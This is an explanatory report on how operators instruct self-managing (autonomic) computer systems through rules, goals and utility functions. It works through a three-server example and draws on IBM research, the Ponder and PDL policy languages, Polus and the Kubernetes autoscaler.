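# Rules, goals and utility functions as ways of instructing self-managing computer systems

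## What an autonomic manager is and how an operator instructs it

In autonomic computing, software manages a computer system day to day, and people state only what they want from the system. IBM launched the idea in 2001 and named it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. An autonomic computing system would likewise install, tune, repair and defend itself.

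A person can express those objectives as rules (if responses take longer than two seconds, add a server), as a goal (responses must take no longer than two seconds) or as a utility function, a formula that assigns each possible state of the system a number for how desirable it is. The choice affects how much the software has to work out for itself, and how well the person responsible for the system can predict what the software will do and correct it when it does something else.

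IBM's case for self-managing systems rested on complexity. In the company's 2001 manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, its head of research, Paul Horn, pointed to operating environments of more than 30 million lines of code and to hundreds of thousands of unfilled computing jobs in the United States. Some estimates put the number of workers needed to support a billion people online at over 200 million. Horn's precedent was the telephone network, where automatic switching in the 1920s let the Bell System meet rising demand without running out of switchboard operators. IBM had a commercial interest in these forecasts, but Horn also made an argument that does not depend on them. A single server may offer hundreds of possible configurations, a company may run thousands of servers, and conditions can change within minutes. Hiring more staff would not help much if decisions have to be made faster than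 people can make them.

Horn wrote that customers wanted to set the business policy and "then have the system figure out the implementation details". The system would hide its complexity, and the best measure of success would be customers who thought about their computers about as often as about their own heartbeat. This prospect is attractive for a customer but less comfortable for the operator, the person who states policies for a system and is responsible for how it runs (the IBM papers use the term "administrator").

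Two IBM researchers, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), turned the manifesto into a research programme. They defined autonomic computing as systems that manage themselves "given high-level objectives from administrators", and they split self-management into four abilities:

- self-configuration, by which a new component fits itself into a running system;
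- self-optimization, the continual search for better settings;
- self-healing, which covers finding and repairing faults;
- self-protection against attacks and cascading failures.

They expected the change to be gradual. Software would first collect information for human decisions, then suggest actions, and only later make lower-level decisions itself. People would make fewer decisions, mostly at a higher level. Kephart was blunter in a 2005 conference talk, *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*. On one slide he wrote "Wrong!" under the prediction that machines would make humans superfluous.

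### The manager's loop

The basic unit in Kephart and Chess's design combines an ordinary computing resource, such as a database, storage device or server, with an autonomic manager. The manager is software that monitors the resource and adjusts it according to policies. It works in a loop of four steps, all of which draw on a shared store of knowledge.

When a web server is slowing down, the manager starts with the monitoring step, measuring how many requests arrive each second and how long each response takes. In the analysis step it interprets these measurements, for instance by estimating whether the rise in demand is a brief spike or the start of a busy afternoon. In the planning step it chooses what to change, perhaps the server's share of processor time or the size of a memory buffer, and in the execution step it makes the change through whatever controls the server exposes. It then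 measures again, because demand has changed in the meantime and the adjustment may not have had the expected effect.

Radu Calinescu (2009), in *Run-Time Connector Synthesis for Autonomic Systems of Systems*, described the shared knowledge as a list of resources and a model of how the system behaves. For each resource, the list separates the quantities the manager can only read from those it can also change. The model predicts the effects of a change. It is usually called a performance model when it estimates the service level (what users experience, such as average response time) that given settings, resources and demand will produce.

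A policy is any statement, supplied from outside this loop, by which an operator guides an autonomic manager. Kephart and Chess described policies as the goals and constraints that govern a system's actions. In *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (2004), White, Hanson and colleagues gave each manager a dedicated interface through which an authorized party can send it new policies and look up the ones in force. One party may be authorized to change only what the manager monitors, while another may be authorized to replace any policy. Their design also requires a manager to reject a policy that would break its existing agreements or contradict policies it already has.

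Once accepted, the policy determines which measurements require a response during analysis and which response the manager selects during planning. The arrangement is convenient because the operator no longer sets the processor share or the buffer size directly, but this indirectness also causes most of the difficulty.

### States, actions and three kinds of policy

In *An Artificial Intelligence Perspective on Autonomic Computing Policies* (2004), Kephart and Walsh classified policies by how specific they are, and later work on self-managing systems adopted their classification. Calinescu noted that they took its two basic concepts, state and action, from artificial intelligence. The definitions below follow those given by members of the same IBM group in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, 2004) and *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart,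 2005).

A state describes the system at one moment as a list of attributes that the manager measures or calculates from measurements. An example is "two servers in use, 300 requests a second, average response time 1.4 seconds". An action moves the system from one state to another. Kephart and Walsh's diagram, which Kephart reused in a 2011 talk, *The Utility of Utility*, shows a current state with three arrows, one for each available action, leading to three possible states. A state is feasible if the system can reach it with the resources it has. For example, a state in which a million users get answers in a hundredth of a second is not feasible on a single small server.

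An *action policy* is a rule that specifies what to do when a stated condition holds. White and colleagues give the example of one that raises an application's processor share by 5% whenever response time exceeds two seconds. Such a rule gives the action that moves the system from one state to another, but not which state its writer wants to reach or why.

A *goal policy* specifies which states are acceptable and leaves the manager to find the actions that reach them. "Response time must not exceed two seconds" is a goal policy. It divides all states into desirable and undesirable ones. Any desirable state satisfies the policy, and Walsh and colleagues observed that it does not direct a system already in one to improve further.

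A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible state of the system. The manager looks for the feasible state with the highest number, and looks again as conditions change. The number can be in any unit, though money is the most common choice. An operator may write the function directly or derive it from a contract that sets payments for good service and penalties for bad service.

Calinescu's formal version makes the difference between the three easier to see. Let S be the set of all combinations of readings that the manager can observe but not change, such as demand and the number of working servers. Let C be the set of all combinations of settings that it can change. (S is narrower than "state" as used above, which includes the settings too.) The three kinds of policy are then three kinds of function:

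- action policy: S × C → C, defined for some combinations only;
- goal policy: S × C → {true, false};
- utility function: S × C → ℝ, the real numbers.

Given the current readings and settings, only the action policy returns new settings, which the manager can apply at once. The other two return a verdict or a score, so something else has to find the settings that produce a good one. This search normally needs the behavioural model, a further function f: S × C → S, which predicts the readings that will follow if the manager chooses certain settings now. Calinescu pointed out that a manager can carry out an action policy even when f is empty, that is, when the manager knows nothing about how the system behaves.

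### Why the three form a hierarchy

White and colleagues ranked action policies lowest, goal policies next and utility functions highest. The ranking follows from which kinds of policy a manager can derive from the others. Given a goal and a model, a manager can plan its actions by searching for one or more steps that lead from the current state to an acceptable one. Given a utility function, it can find actions by optimization, predicting the outcome of each available setting, scoring the outcomes and choosing the setting with the highest score. A utility function also produces goals, since the best feasible state at any moment is the manager's target, which changes with demand.

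The derivation works in only one direction. A rule that adds processor time above two seconds does not show whether its author would have accepted 2.5 seconds to save money. A goal preserves more information, but it still does not record how strongly one state is preferred to another. Kephart described utility functions as extensions of goals. A goal is equivalent to a utility function that assigns 1 to every acceptable state and 0 to every other state.

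An operator who writes an action policy does the planning in advance, using their own understanding of the system. Walsh and colleagues objected to such policies because they require intimate knowledge of low-level details. Higher-level policies leave the planning to the manager, whose model must then be good enough for the job. Kephart described why this is difficult: models have to adjust quickly, from little data, to noisy and changing conditions. If a model underestimates response times, the manager can derive a bad action from a well-stated goal.

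"Highest" therefore describes how much the operator leaves to the manager. The IBM researchers also regarded it as a recommendation. Kephart wrote that the key to the future lay in goals and utility functions, and regretted that most earlier research on policies had concerned rules. He conceded in the same paper that people find utility functions difficult and awkward to specify.

### Two applications and three servers

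A small example, in which three servers must be divided between two applications, is used to compare rules, goals and utility functions. Its layout comes from a prototype data center that Walsh and colleagues built. Their measurements appear in the detailed account of utility functions.

The first application is a web trading site where customers look up prices and place orders. Demand varies from minute to minute, and the service level that matters is average response time. The second is a batch job, a long run of calculations. No customer waits for the results while it runs, but they are needed eventually. The job gets through more work with more servers.

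Each application has its own autonomic manager, called an application manager, which tunes the application's settings. A separate resource arbiter divides the servers between the two applications. If each server works for one application at a time and none stands idle, the arbiter can choose among four divisions, giving the trading site none, one, two or all three of the servers. Reassigning a server takes time because it has to finish its current work and switch software first. In the prototype, the application managers worked on a scale of seconds and the arbiter on a scale of minutes.

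Suppose the operator wants trading customers to get answers within two seconds on average. Early in the day, one server is enough. As demand climbs, the site needs a second server and then the third. Eventually demand is so high that no division of the servers keeps the average under two seconds, even with the batch job stopped. The operator can still describe a state with fast trading, but the system can no longer reach it. The operator may be asleep or busy, so what happens next depends on a policy written earlier, quite possibly by someone who did not anticipate this situation.

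### Four tests of operator control

The word "control" is too vague to determine which kind of policy serves the operator best in a case like this one. The four tests below are original to this report. Kephart and Chess raised several of the concerns behind them but did not present them as tests.

Can the operator foresee what the manager will do? In the example, the operator must be able to predict in the morning, from the policy and a guess about demand, how many servers the batch job will have at the peak, and not just be confident that the manager will do something sensible.

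An operator can correctly predict what a system will do and still dislike the outcome, because the policy left out something that mattered. Kephart and Chess thought that autonomic systems would greatly reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in specifying goals. They asked for help in stating goals correctly and for systems that behave reasonably even when the goals are wrong. For instance, they wanted some systems to tell the operator when resources run short and offer alternatives.

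Kephart and Chess expected that operators would find it very difficult to trace an unwanted action to its cause and correct it, since a policy affects the system only indirectly. If the trading site ends up with too few servers, the fault may lie in the policy, the measurements or the performance model, and rewriting the policy will not fix a faulty sensor. A correction also must not disrupt cases the manager already handles well.

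Writing rules requires familiarity with the machinery, while writing a utility function requires stating explicitly how much several competing things are worth relative to one another. Kephart and Chess remarked that even an instruction as simple as "maximize utility" requires a person to supply a complicated function of many attributes. They wanted psychologists to help find a balance between overwhelming people with questions and giving them too few options. IBM's starting point was a shortage of skilled staff, and a policy that gave complete foresight but took a week of expert work for every application would not relieve that shortage.

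## Action policies: rules that say what to do when a condition holds

Action policies leave an autonomic manager less to work out than the other two kinds of policy. Most follow the event-condition-action pattern, in which the manager carries out an action when an event occurs and a condition holds. The event is whatever prompts the manager to check the rule, such as a new measurement, an alarm or a timer. The condition is a test of the facts at that moment. *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) gives the example of a rule that starts more web servers when 95% of them take longer than two seconds to respond and spare resources are available. Threshold autoscaling, which many cloud services offer, uses the same pattern.

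### From a device's reading to a command

Two well-known languages for such rules are older than IBM's autonomic computing initiative. One is Ponder, from Imperial College London, which Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari, in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, called the broadest and most influential rule-based policy language. Damianou, Dulay and colleagues (2000), in *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*, illustrated it with a security rule:

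| Part | Ponder text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| on | `3*loginfail(userid)` | The event is three failed logins in a row under the same user name |
| subject | `/NRegion/SecAdmin` | The region's security administrator, a person or a program, must act |
| target | `/NRegion/users ^ {userid}` | The action applies to that user's account |
| do | `t.disable() -> s.log(userid)` | Disable the account, then record the user name |

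Ponder also lets the writer add a condition, which this rule does not need, and an instruction for what to do if the action fails. An operator can predict exactly what the rule will do. The rule also has an obvious weakness, because anyone who knows a colleague's user name can lock that colleague out by typing three wrong passwords.

The other language, the Policy Description Language (PDL), came from Bell Labs. *A Policy Description Language* (Lobo, Bhatia and Naqvi, 1999) defines a policy as a function from a series of events to a set of actions. A PDL rule has the form "event causes action if condition". Bell Labs used PDL rules to detect alarms, bring in backup equipment and control congestion in a softswitch, a software-controlled telephone switch.

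*Monitors for History-Based Policies* (Chomicki and Lobo, 2001) describes how that system turns messages from devices into commands. When an operator loads a policy, a policy server registers with every device that can produce the events the policy mentions. Software around each device intercepts its messages and translates them into events with values attached, such as a response time. The server passes each event to an evaluator, which groups events that arrive close together into an "epoch" and treats them as simultaneous. The evaluator then checks the epoch against the rules and returns a set of actions. The software around the relevant device translates each action into a command that the device accepts.

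Nothing along this path estimates whether the command will help. The person who wrote the rule had to judge that in advance.

### Two rules for three servers

The example below applies two rules, written in PDL's notation, to the data center where a trading site and a batch job share three servers. All the figures are invented.

```
trading(Time, Others) causes moveToTrading if Time > 2, Others > 0.
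batch(Queue, Others) causes moveToBatch if Queue > 100, Others > 0.
```

The trading rule moves one server to the trading site when the site's average response time exceeds two seconds. The batch rule moves one server to the batch job when more than 100 calculations are waiting. Both rules use `Others`, the number of servers that the other application holds, to avoid taking a server that does not exist.

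Early in the day, one server keeps the site fast, two keep the queue short, and neither rule fires. Now suppose that demand has climbed until the site needs all three servers. It averages 2.6 seconds with two and 1.5 seconds with three. Between one reading and the next, 40 new calculations join the batch queue, and a server assigned to the batch job can complete 60. If servers could switch instantly, the readings would run like this:

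| Reading | Trading servers | Batch servers | Response time | Batch queue | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 s | 80 | trading |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 s | 120 | batch |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 s | 100 | trading |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 s | 140 | batch |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 s | 120 | both |

For four readings one server moves back and forth, a pattern engineers call oscillation. The rules trigger each other through the system they control, because giving the site a third server lengthens the queue, and giving the server back slows the site. They do not contradict each other during these readings, since only one condition holds at each. In a real data center, oscillation would do more harm than the table suggests, because a server does no useful work for either application while it is switching.

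At the fifth reading, both conditions hold and the rules require opposite actions. If the manager carries out both, it moves one server each way and the division stays the same. If it carries out only one, the rules do not specify which. Huebscher and McCann described the same conflict between two layers of a web application that together request more resources than the system has. They suggested resolving it with an additional mechanism, such as giving the web server priority.

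If the operator gives the trading rule priority whenever both rules fire, the oscillation continues, because the priority has no effect at readings when only the batch rule fires. The site is slow at every other reading, and the queue still grows by 20 calculations every two readings.

At peak demand the site takes, say, three seconds even with all three servers. An operator who has given trading priority would expect the site to keep them all. But the batch job has no servers, so `Others > 0` is false and the trading rule cannot fire. The queue is long, so the batch rule fires alone and takes a server from the site. At the next reading both rules fire, trading's priority returns the server to the site, and the cycle starts again. The `Others > 0` clause, which prevents impossible requests, therefore also disables the priority. Huebscher and McCann's rule includes a similar clause about available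 resources, so it does nothing once they run out.

### Thresholds that prevent oscillation

The operator could stop the oscillation by letting the batch rule take a server only when the trading site's average response time is less than one second. But to choose one second rather than 1.5, the operator must know how much slower the site becomes when it loses a server.

*PS*, Aib and Boutaba's paper on a policy simulator, uses a more careful pair of rules for a company that hosts web applications. Load here is a fraction of the capacity of the servers in use. One rule adds a server when load reaches an upper threshold. The other releases a server when load falls to a lower threshold, if more than one is in use. The lower threshold must be less than half the upper one.

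Setting the lower threshold below half the upper one keeps the manager from repeatedly adding and releasing a server. If *n* servers run at load *L*, releasing one raises the load to *L* × *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2*L* with two servers and less with more. A load below half the upper threshold therefore stays below the upper threshold after a release, and the manager has no reason to add the server back. Adding a server lowers the load to *L* × *n*/(*n* + 1), which is at least half of *L*, so a load that has reached the upper threshold stays above the lower one.

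This reasoning assumes steady demand and a single application. It does not help when two applications compete for the same servers, as they do in the illustration, because giving more servers to one leaves fewer for the other.

### Finding conflicts before and during operation

Software can find some conflicts by comparing the text of the rules. Lupu and Sloman, in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, gave the example of one policy that requires an activity and another that forbids it. According to *Modality Conflicts*, a slide from Imperial College, a program can detect such potential conflicts without understanding the policies, by checking whether they overlap in who acts, on what, and with which action.

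The two server rules would pass this check, since neither forbids anything. Recognizing that `moveToTrading` and `moveToBatch` undo each other requires knowledge of the data center. In *Policy conflict analysis for diffserv quality of service management*, Charalambides, Flegkas and colleagues (2009) handled such cases by having an expert describe in advance which situations count as conflicts in a particular kind of network. Their tool translated Ponder rules and models of the equipment into a logic for reasoning about events over time, then searched for those situations.

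Charalambides and colleagues distinguished conflicts that analysis can find when someone writes the rules from conflicts that depend on the state of the running system. People usually fix the first kind by amending the rules. Charalambides and colleagues wanted the second kind resolved automatically by further rules written beforehand, because a delay could be catastrophic for traffic such as voice calls. Huebscher and McCann were less confident in automation and wrote that a person may have to settle conflicts as they arise. In the three-server example, asking a person is reasonable if someone is on duty and the answer will hold for the afternoon, but much less useful if the manager repeats the question at every second reading.

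PDL handles conflicts at run time through constraints. The operator could write:

```
never moveToTrading ∧ moveToBatch
```

A program called a monitor then checks each set of actions before it reaches the devices and removes enough of them to satisfy the constraint. The monitor can cancel or delay an action. Chomicki and Lobo recommended delay for an action that is unlikely to come up again and still makes sense later. Cancellation fits better here, because moving the server may not make sense later, and the next reading will trigger the move again if it is still necessary.

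Their monitors cancel no more actions than necessary, but unless the operator sets priorities, they choose arbitrarily among conflicting actions. The constraint also covers only actions in the same epoch. If the trading site and the batch job send their readings far enough apart in time, the evaluator places them in different epochs and the monitor detects no conflict. PDL can extend a constraint over time, for example by forbidding a move to the batch job immediately after a move to trading. In the illustration, this would slow the oscillation but not end it.

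Cancelling a single action can also separate actions that belong together. In his slides *Conflict Resolution in Policy Management*, Chomicki described a shop where an order causes the system to mail the product and charge the customer's credit card, while finding a defect stops the mailing. If the monitor cancels only the mailing, the customer pays for a product that never arrives. Forbidding the charge whenever a defect occurs could also block unrelated charges to the same card, such as one for a phone call. The alternative is to ignore the order, which cancels every action it caused.

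But ignoring the event can also be wrong. Chomicki and Lobo described a customer who tries to enroll in a CD club twice. The second attempt triggers both the welcome offer for new members and the refusal for existing ones. Ignoring the attempt would suppress both responses, but the customer should still receive the refusal. The operator therefore has to decide how the monitor should resolve each conflict, which adds to the work of writing the rules.

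### Missing cases and chains of rules

A rule set may also fail to cover a situation that its writer did not foresee. The illustrative batch rule can take the trading site's only server if the queue grows long enough in the morning, leaving the site unable to respond to requests. If the site then reports no average response time because there are no responses to measure, the trading rule never fires and the site stays down. Aib and Boutaba's release rule avoids this by applying only when more than one server is in use.

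Kephart pointed out that rules can also fail to cover more ordinary situations. An operator might write a rule to update the operating system every four months, but IBM researchers who studied administrators at work found reasons to postpone such an update, including concerns about software compatibility and a system too busy to shut down. Each exception requires another condition or another rule. Kephart concluded that people would have to develop policies by revising them repeatedly, with room for flexible interpretation, which an action policy does not provide.

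Rules can also set off other rules, sometimes by design. In Aib and Boutaba's hosting company, one rule generates an event whenever a customer's service falls below the promised availability, and that event triggers a second rule, which credits the customer's account. If availability falls short three times within a month, another rule ends the contract. So the company can lose a customer because it was late adding a server, even though the rule for adding servers contains nothing about contracts.

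Resolving conflicts can also start chains. Some PDL rules respond to the absence of an event, and Chomicki warned that ignoring an event to settle one conflict may trigger new actions. With such rules, it may be impossible to avoid every conflict by ignoring events.

### Simulating a rule set

An operator can look for these effects by first running the rules on a simulated system. Aib and Boutaba built their simulator for this purpose, after observing that there was no established theory for checking whether a set of management rules was correct, let alone efficient.

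Aib and Boutaba tested different orders in which the manager could carry out rules that had already fired. The hosting company drew servers from one pool for several customers, so when several rules requested servers, some had to wait. They compared five orderings: by the expected penalty for delay, by how soon availability would break the contract, by how soon availability would begin to decline, by order of arrival, and at random. They ran 200 simulations in batches of five, with each contract lasting six simulated months, and judged each ordering by the company's profit.

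No ordering of the rules was always best. Putting the largest expected penalty first produced the highest profit in 43% of cases, and random order did so in 13%. In one batch, ordering by the time until a breach of contract earned 1,900% more than ordering by arrival. In another, ordering by penalty earned 9,000% more than ordering by time until a breach. Percentages this large probably reflect a very small profit in the less profitable run, so they are a poor guide to typical differences. But they show that an operator could read every rule correctly and still misjudge the result, which also depended on how the manager scheduled the rules.

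Aib and Boutaba found it computationally infeasible to work out the most profitable settings in advance, even for this simple contract. They recommended that a company simulate the contracts and servers it plans to use. Their own simulations took about 86 days of processor time in total. These simulations used a standard statistical model of random customer requests, and a rule set that performs well on such traffic may behave differently during a sudden surge.

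### One rule compared with many

Huebscher and McCann called simplicity the biggest strength of rules, which they considered fairly straightforward to write, though tedious for complex systems. Their argument is persuasive for a rule that acts alone. For example, before the Ponder login rule runs, a security officer can read it, object to it, and change three attempts to five without affecting anything else.

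The IBM researchers' objection that rules require intimate knowledge of low-level details applies even to the short server rules. They are quick to write, but choosing thresholds that do not cause oscillation requires understanding how response time depends on the number of servers, which is much the same knowledge that a performance model contains. The operator also has to revise the thresholds whenever the software or hardware changes. Kephart expected people to need help writing large rule sets and hoped that machine learning could eventually produce many of the rules. Learned rules would save labour, but the operator would no longer know from experience why a threshold has the value it does.

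The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules. A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs that might interact, and some conflicts involve three or more rules at once. Aib and Boutaba's published listing has only 14 rules, but as written, the same event triggers both the rule that adds a server and the rule that releases one, which is probably a misprint.

An operator of a large rule set may also want to know what could cause a particular action, such as taking the last server from the trading site. Calculating what PDL rules will do in response to known events is comparatively easy, but *Reasoning about Policies using Logic Programs*, a Bell Labs paper, showed that finding a series of events that would produce given actions has high computational complexity, even for a simplified version of PDL. Charalambides and colleagues thought that the difficulty of analysing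 policies was one reason few network operators had adopted policy-based management by 2009.

The operator of a large rule set may have to run simulations to foresee its behaviour, just as the operator of an optimizer might. Rules are still easier to diagnose after something has gone wrong. From a log of the rules that fired, the operator of the three servers could quickly find the batch rule and the reading that triggered it. Correcting the rule is harder, since changing the batch job's threshold also changes when the trading site can get its servers back.

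## Goal policies: naming the states the system should reach

The operator wanted fast responses for trading customers and some progress on the batch job, but neither server rule specified these aims. A goal policy specifies them directly, as conditions that an acceptable state must meet.

The operator might require trading responses to average two seconds or less and the batch job to have at least one server. A state is acceptable only if it meets both conditions. Each further condition can only shrink the set of acceptable states, and the operator cannot tell from the wording alone whether the system can reach any that remain.

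### Finding the actions

Planning requires more knowledge than the other ways of finding actions that reach a goal. The planner's model lists when each action is possible and what effects it has. Kephart warned that these lists will often be incomplete in a real data center, and that conditions may change while the manager is carrying out a plan. The planner therefore has to keep checking its progress and plan again when something goes wrong.

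A feedback controller needs less information, only which way to adjust a setting and roughly how far. Like a thermostat, it measures how far a reading is from its target, makes a correction that depends on the gap, and measures again. However, it usually reacts after service has worsened. It can also overshoot if it makes a second correction before the first has taken effect, which is a real risk when a server takes minutes to switch applications.

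Engineers can also derive the actions before the system runs, a process called policy refinement. In *A Goal-based Approach to Policy Refinement* (2004), Bandara, Lupu and colleagues described a system in a logic of events and their effects, then used abductive reasoning to work backwards from a desired state to operations that would bring it about. For example, suppose the desired state is "the trading site has three servers". Attaching a third server requires one with the trading software installed, installing the software requires an idle server, and freeing a server requires the batch job to save its work. Reversing these steps gives a plan to save the batch job's work, install the trading software on the freed server and attach it to the site.

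Bandara, Lupu and colleagues later combined such sequences with events and constraints to produce complete policies, in *Policy Refinement for IP Differentiated Services Quality of Service Management*. An operator can read these policies before using them, an advantage over planning during operation, but they can become outdated when the equipment changes. In *Policy Refinement*, Craven, Lobo and colleagues included a separate "re-refinement" stage after breaking a policy down, turning it into operations and deploying it. Network engineers' "intents", or statements of a desired outcome, can become outdated in the same way.

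### Unity: components that find their own place

Unity, IBM's prototype data center, used goals to configure itself. Chess, Segal and colleagues, in *Unity*, called the technique "goal-driven self-assembly". Ideally, each component started with only a short description of its role, such as "join policy repository cluster 17", and the address of a registry, which is a directory of running components. The component then went through these steps:

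1. It searched the registry for components that could supply the services it needed.
2. It contacted them and arranged to use those services. One of the first was the policy repository, which supplied the policies for its role.
3. Once it had everything it needed, it added itself to the registry so that later components could find it.

The components connected to one another without knowing in advance where the others were. But Chess and colleagues admitted that the system "cheats", because the resource arbiter decided which components the data center needed and arranged for them to start. The components did not work this out from the goal. Each also needed some built-in policies, since it could not fetch any until a repository was running.

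Unity continued to pursue some goals after start-up. *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004) described how the arbiter kept the intended number of policy repositories running. When a monitoring component reported that one had failed, the arbiter started a replacement. It avoided machines that already hosted a member of the same cluster or had hosted one that failed. An operator could predict that the cluster would return to its intended size, but not necessarily which machine would host the replacement. On a small network, repeated failures could eventually rule out every machine.

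### Polus: goals compared with 76 rules

*Polus* (Uttamchandani, Voruganti and colleagues, 2004) gives the most direct comparison of goals with rules. Polus was an IBM program for managing storage networks. Its goals were service thresholds, such as a throughput of at least 40 megabytes per second for every client.

The operator also gave Polus rules of thumb about its actions. For example, the operator would state that prefetching (reading data into memory before a program requests it) improves throughput, needs memory and suits programs that read data in sequence. The operator did not have to supply exact thresholds, because Polus first recorded what happened when people took each action and then estimated them. It might estimate, for instance, that prefetching helps only when more than 20% of memory is free. It kept revising these estimates during operation.

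When the system missed a goal, Polus looked for the component responsible and used its knowledge to list actions likely to help. It then simulated several steps ahead to choose among them, weighing their overhead, their side effects and its confidence in its estimates. This look-ahead could detect a system switching back and forth between two states, as the three servers did under the trading and batch rules. Polus also logged the available options and its choice, so an operator could later find out why it had acted.

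Uttamchandani and colleagues tested Polus on a simulated storage network against a manager that followed event-condition-action rules. Both could take four actions: prefetching, copying data to another volume (replication), making a backup, and changing how long new data waited in memory before going to disk (the write delay). The rule-based manager needed 76 rules, which filled seven pages. Polus needed one short entry for each action. The comparison covered five kinds of situation:

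| Situation | Example | Rule-based manager | Polus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one action helps | Throughput is 80 MB/s, the goal is 100 | Had the right amount of prefetching in its rules | Usually chose the same action, but increased it in steps |
| Two actions look equally suitable | Throughput is 80 MB/s, the goal is 100, and reads are mostly random | Had the correct thresholds from the start | Tried prefetching, which lowered throughput, then replication |
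| The system misses two goals | Throughput is 80 MB/s against a goal of 100, and delay is 6 milliseconds against 4.5 | Used memory for prefetching and missed the delay goal | Combined prefetching with a change to the write delay |
| One action sets off others | A backup is due within a four-hour window | Started the backup, which led to replication | Looked ahead and postponed the backup |
| An earlier action becomes harmful | Large sequential reads give way to small random ones | Needed separate rules to undo prefetching | Could undo it without further instructions |

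The test favoured each manager in different ways. Uttamchandani and colleagues assumed that the thresholds in the rules were already correct, although finding them is much of the work of writing rules. They also assumed that the rules of thumb were complete and accurate, and that conditions stayed constant while an action took effect. They acknowledged that more rules could have prevented the chain of actions that followed the backup. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that goals spare the operator from anticipating every case than that rules cannot handle those cases.

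The second situation matters most for predicting the system's behavior. Given a goal of 100 MB/s, Polus first lowered throughput, when an operator could reasonably have expected it to rise. Uttamchandani and colleagues called this the system's "weak-spot" and warned that with more than four actions, the side effects of wrong attempts might prevent Polus from ever reaching the goal.

### A goal for the three servers

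In the three-server data center, the operator could replace both rules with one goal:

```
average trading response time ≤ 2 seconds
and batch servers ≥ 1
```

Suppose the manager has an accurate performance model. The figures below are invented but follow a standard queueing formula in which response time is 0.81 seconds divided by 1 − *u*, where *u* is the fraction of the trading servers' capacity in use. "Overloaded" means that requests arrive faster than the servers can answer them, so waiting times keep growing.

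| Demand | 1 trading, 2 batch | 2 trading, 1 batch | 3 trading, 0 batch | Acceptable divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | 1 or 2 trading servers |
| Late morning | 4.3 s | 1.4 s | 1.1 s | 2 trading servers |
| Afternoon | overloaded | 2.6 s | 1.5 s | none |
| Peak | overloaded | overloaded | 3.0 s | none |

In the late morning the goal works very well. Only one division is acceptable, the manager can find it without trial and error, and the operator did not have to choose a threshold for moving a server.

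Early in the morning two divisions of the servers are acceptable, and the manager may stop at either. If it moves servers only when the current state is unacceptable, an operator cannot predict the division from the demand and the goal alone, because it also depends on what happened before. A site that starts the day with one server keeps one. If demand falls in the evening from its late-morning level back to its early-morning level, the site keeps its two servers, and the batch job runs at half the speed it could.

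Chess and colleagues gave a case in which such a choice matters. One application serves an automated process that works correctly as long as its service level meets the minimum, and another serves website users. When several divisions meet both goals, the owner would prefer the one that gives the website users the fastest responses. Two simple goals do not include that preference, so programmers would probably have to write special code for the arbiter.

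In the afternoon, no division of the three servers meets the goal. With two servers the trading site is 0.6 seconds too slow, and with three it is fast but the batch job stops. Under the goal as written, both outcomes are as unacceptable as shutting down the trading site and giving all three servers to the batch job. The operator cannot tell from the policy whether the manager will keep the current division, report an error or follow some default that a programmer chose.

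A manager may not detect that its goals conflict. Kephart described a database that has to answer a certain number of queries per minute and complete a full backup every 24 hours. An optimizer might find that the queries need 25% more bandwidth and 10% more memory, while a planner finds that the backup must start immediately at high priority. The two conclusions are in different terms, and the manager may reach them at different times, so it has no simple way to check whether it can carry out both.

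### Partial repairs

Because demand is uncertain, one fix is for the manager to estimate each division's probability of meeting the goal and choose the division with the highest, much as IBM's Tivoli product used an estimated probability of breach. In the early morning, the manager would then give trading two servers, because two are more likely than one to withstand a sudden rise in demand. But it would do so even if the second server raised the probability only from 98% to 99% and the batch job lost half its capacity. Maximizing the probability also treats an average of 2.1 seconds and one of 20 seconds as the same failure. When no division can meet the goal, every probability is zero and the manager again has no basis for choosing.

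The operator could instead rank the conditions, with the trading site first. In the afternoon, this ranking gives the site all three servers. At the peak, however, no division of the servers meets the trading condition, so a manager that applies the ranking literally moves on to the batch condition and takes a server from the trading site when customers need it most. The operator could avoid this by adding a fallback goal, such as an average of four seconds, but would then need another for when four seconds is out of reach.

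A third possibility is for the manager to come as close to the goal as it can. This is often sensible when the goal has a single condition, and at the peak it would keep all three servers on trading. If the goal has two conditions, the manager has to compare a delay of 0.6 seconds with the loss of the batch job's only server. The operator then has to specify how much each shortfall matters, which is already much of the information in a utility function.

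### Targets in current autoscalers

Operators today often meet goal policies in the form of autoscaling targets. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running applications on groups of computers, has a component called the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler. It adjusts the number of replicas, or running copies of an application, to keep a measurement near a target. The official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives the formula, in which the outer brackets mean rounding up:

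```
desired replicas = ⌈current replicas × current value / target value⌉
```

The formula contains a simple performance model, which assumes that the replicas share a fixed amount of work equally, so doubling their number halves the load on each. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 replicas use 90% of their processor allowance on average, and the target is 75%. Since 50 × 90/75 = 60, the autoscaler adds ten replicas.

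By default, the autoscaler repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing while the reading is within 10% of the target. A target of 75% therefore makes anything from 67.5% to 82.5% acceptable. Before removing replicas, the autoscaler uses the highest replica count it calculated in the last five minutes, which reduces oscillation. A range with both a lower and an upper limit also gives the manager less freedom in the early morning than the two-second goal did, because having too many servers now counts as a failure too.

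If the autoscaler cannot reach its target for a single application, it stops at the maximum number of replicas set by the operator. If that maximum were 52 in the example, each replica would run at about 87%. When there are several measurements, the autoscaler calculates a replica count for each and uses the largest. This is a reasonable way to settle conflicts if extra replicas cost only money, but the formula does not account for what another application loses when the two compete for the same machines.

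The operator can also set a minimum. Kubernetes (2026) announced that version 1.37 lets the autoscaler reduce some applications to zero replicas by default and start them again when an outside measurement changes. This saves money on a batch job with an empty queue, but new work has to wait for the first replica to start.

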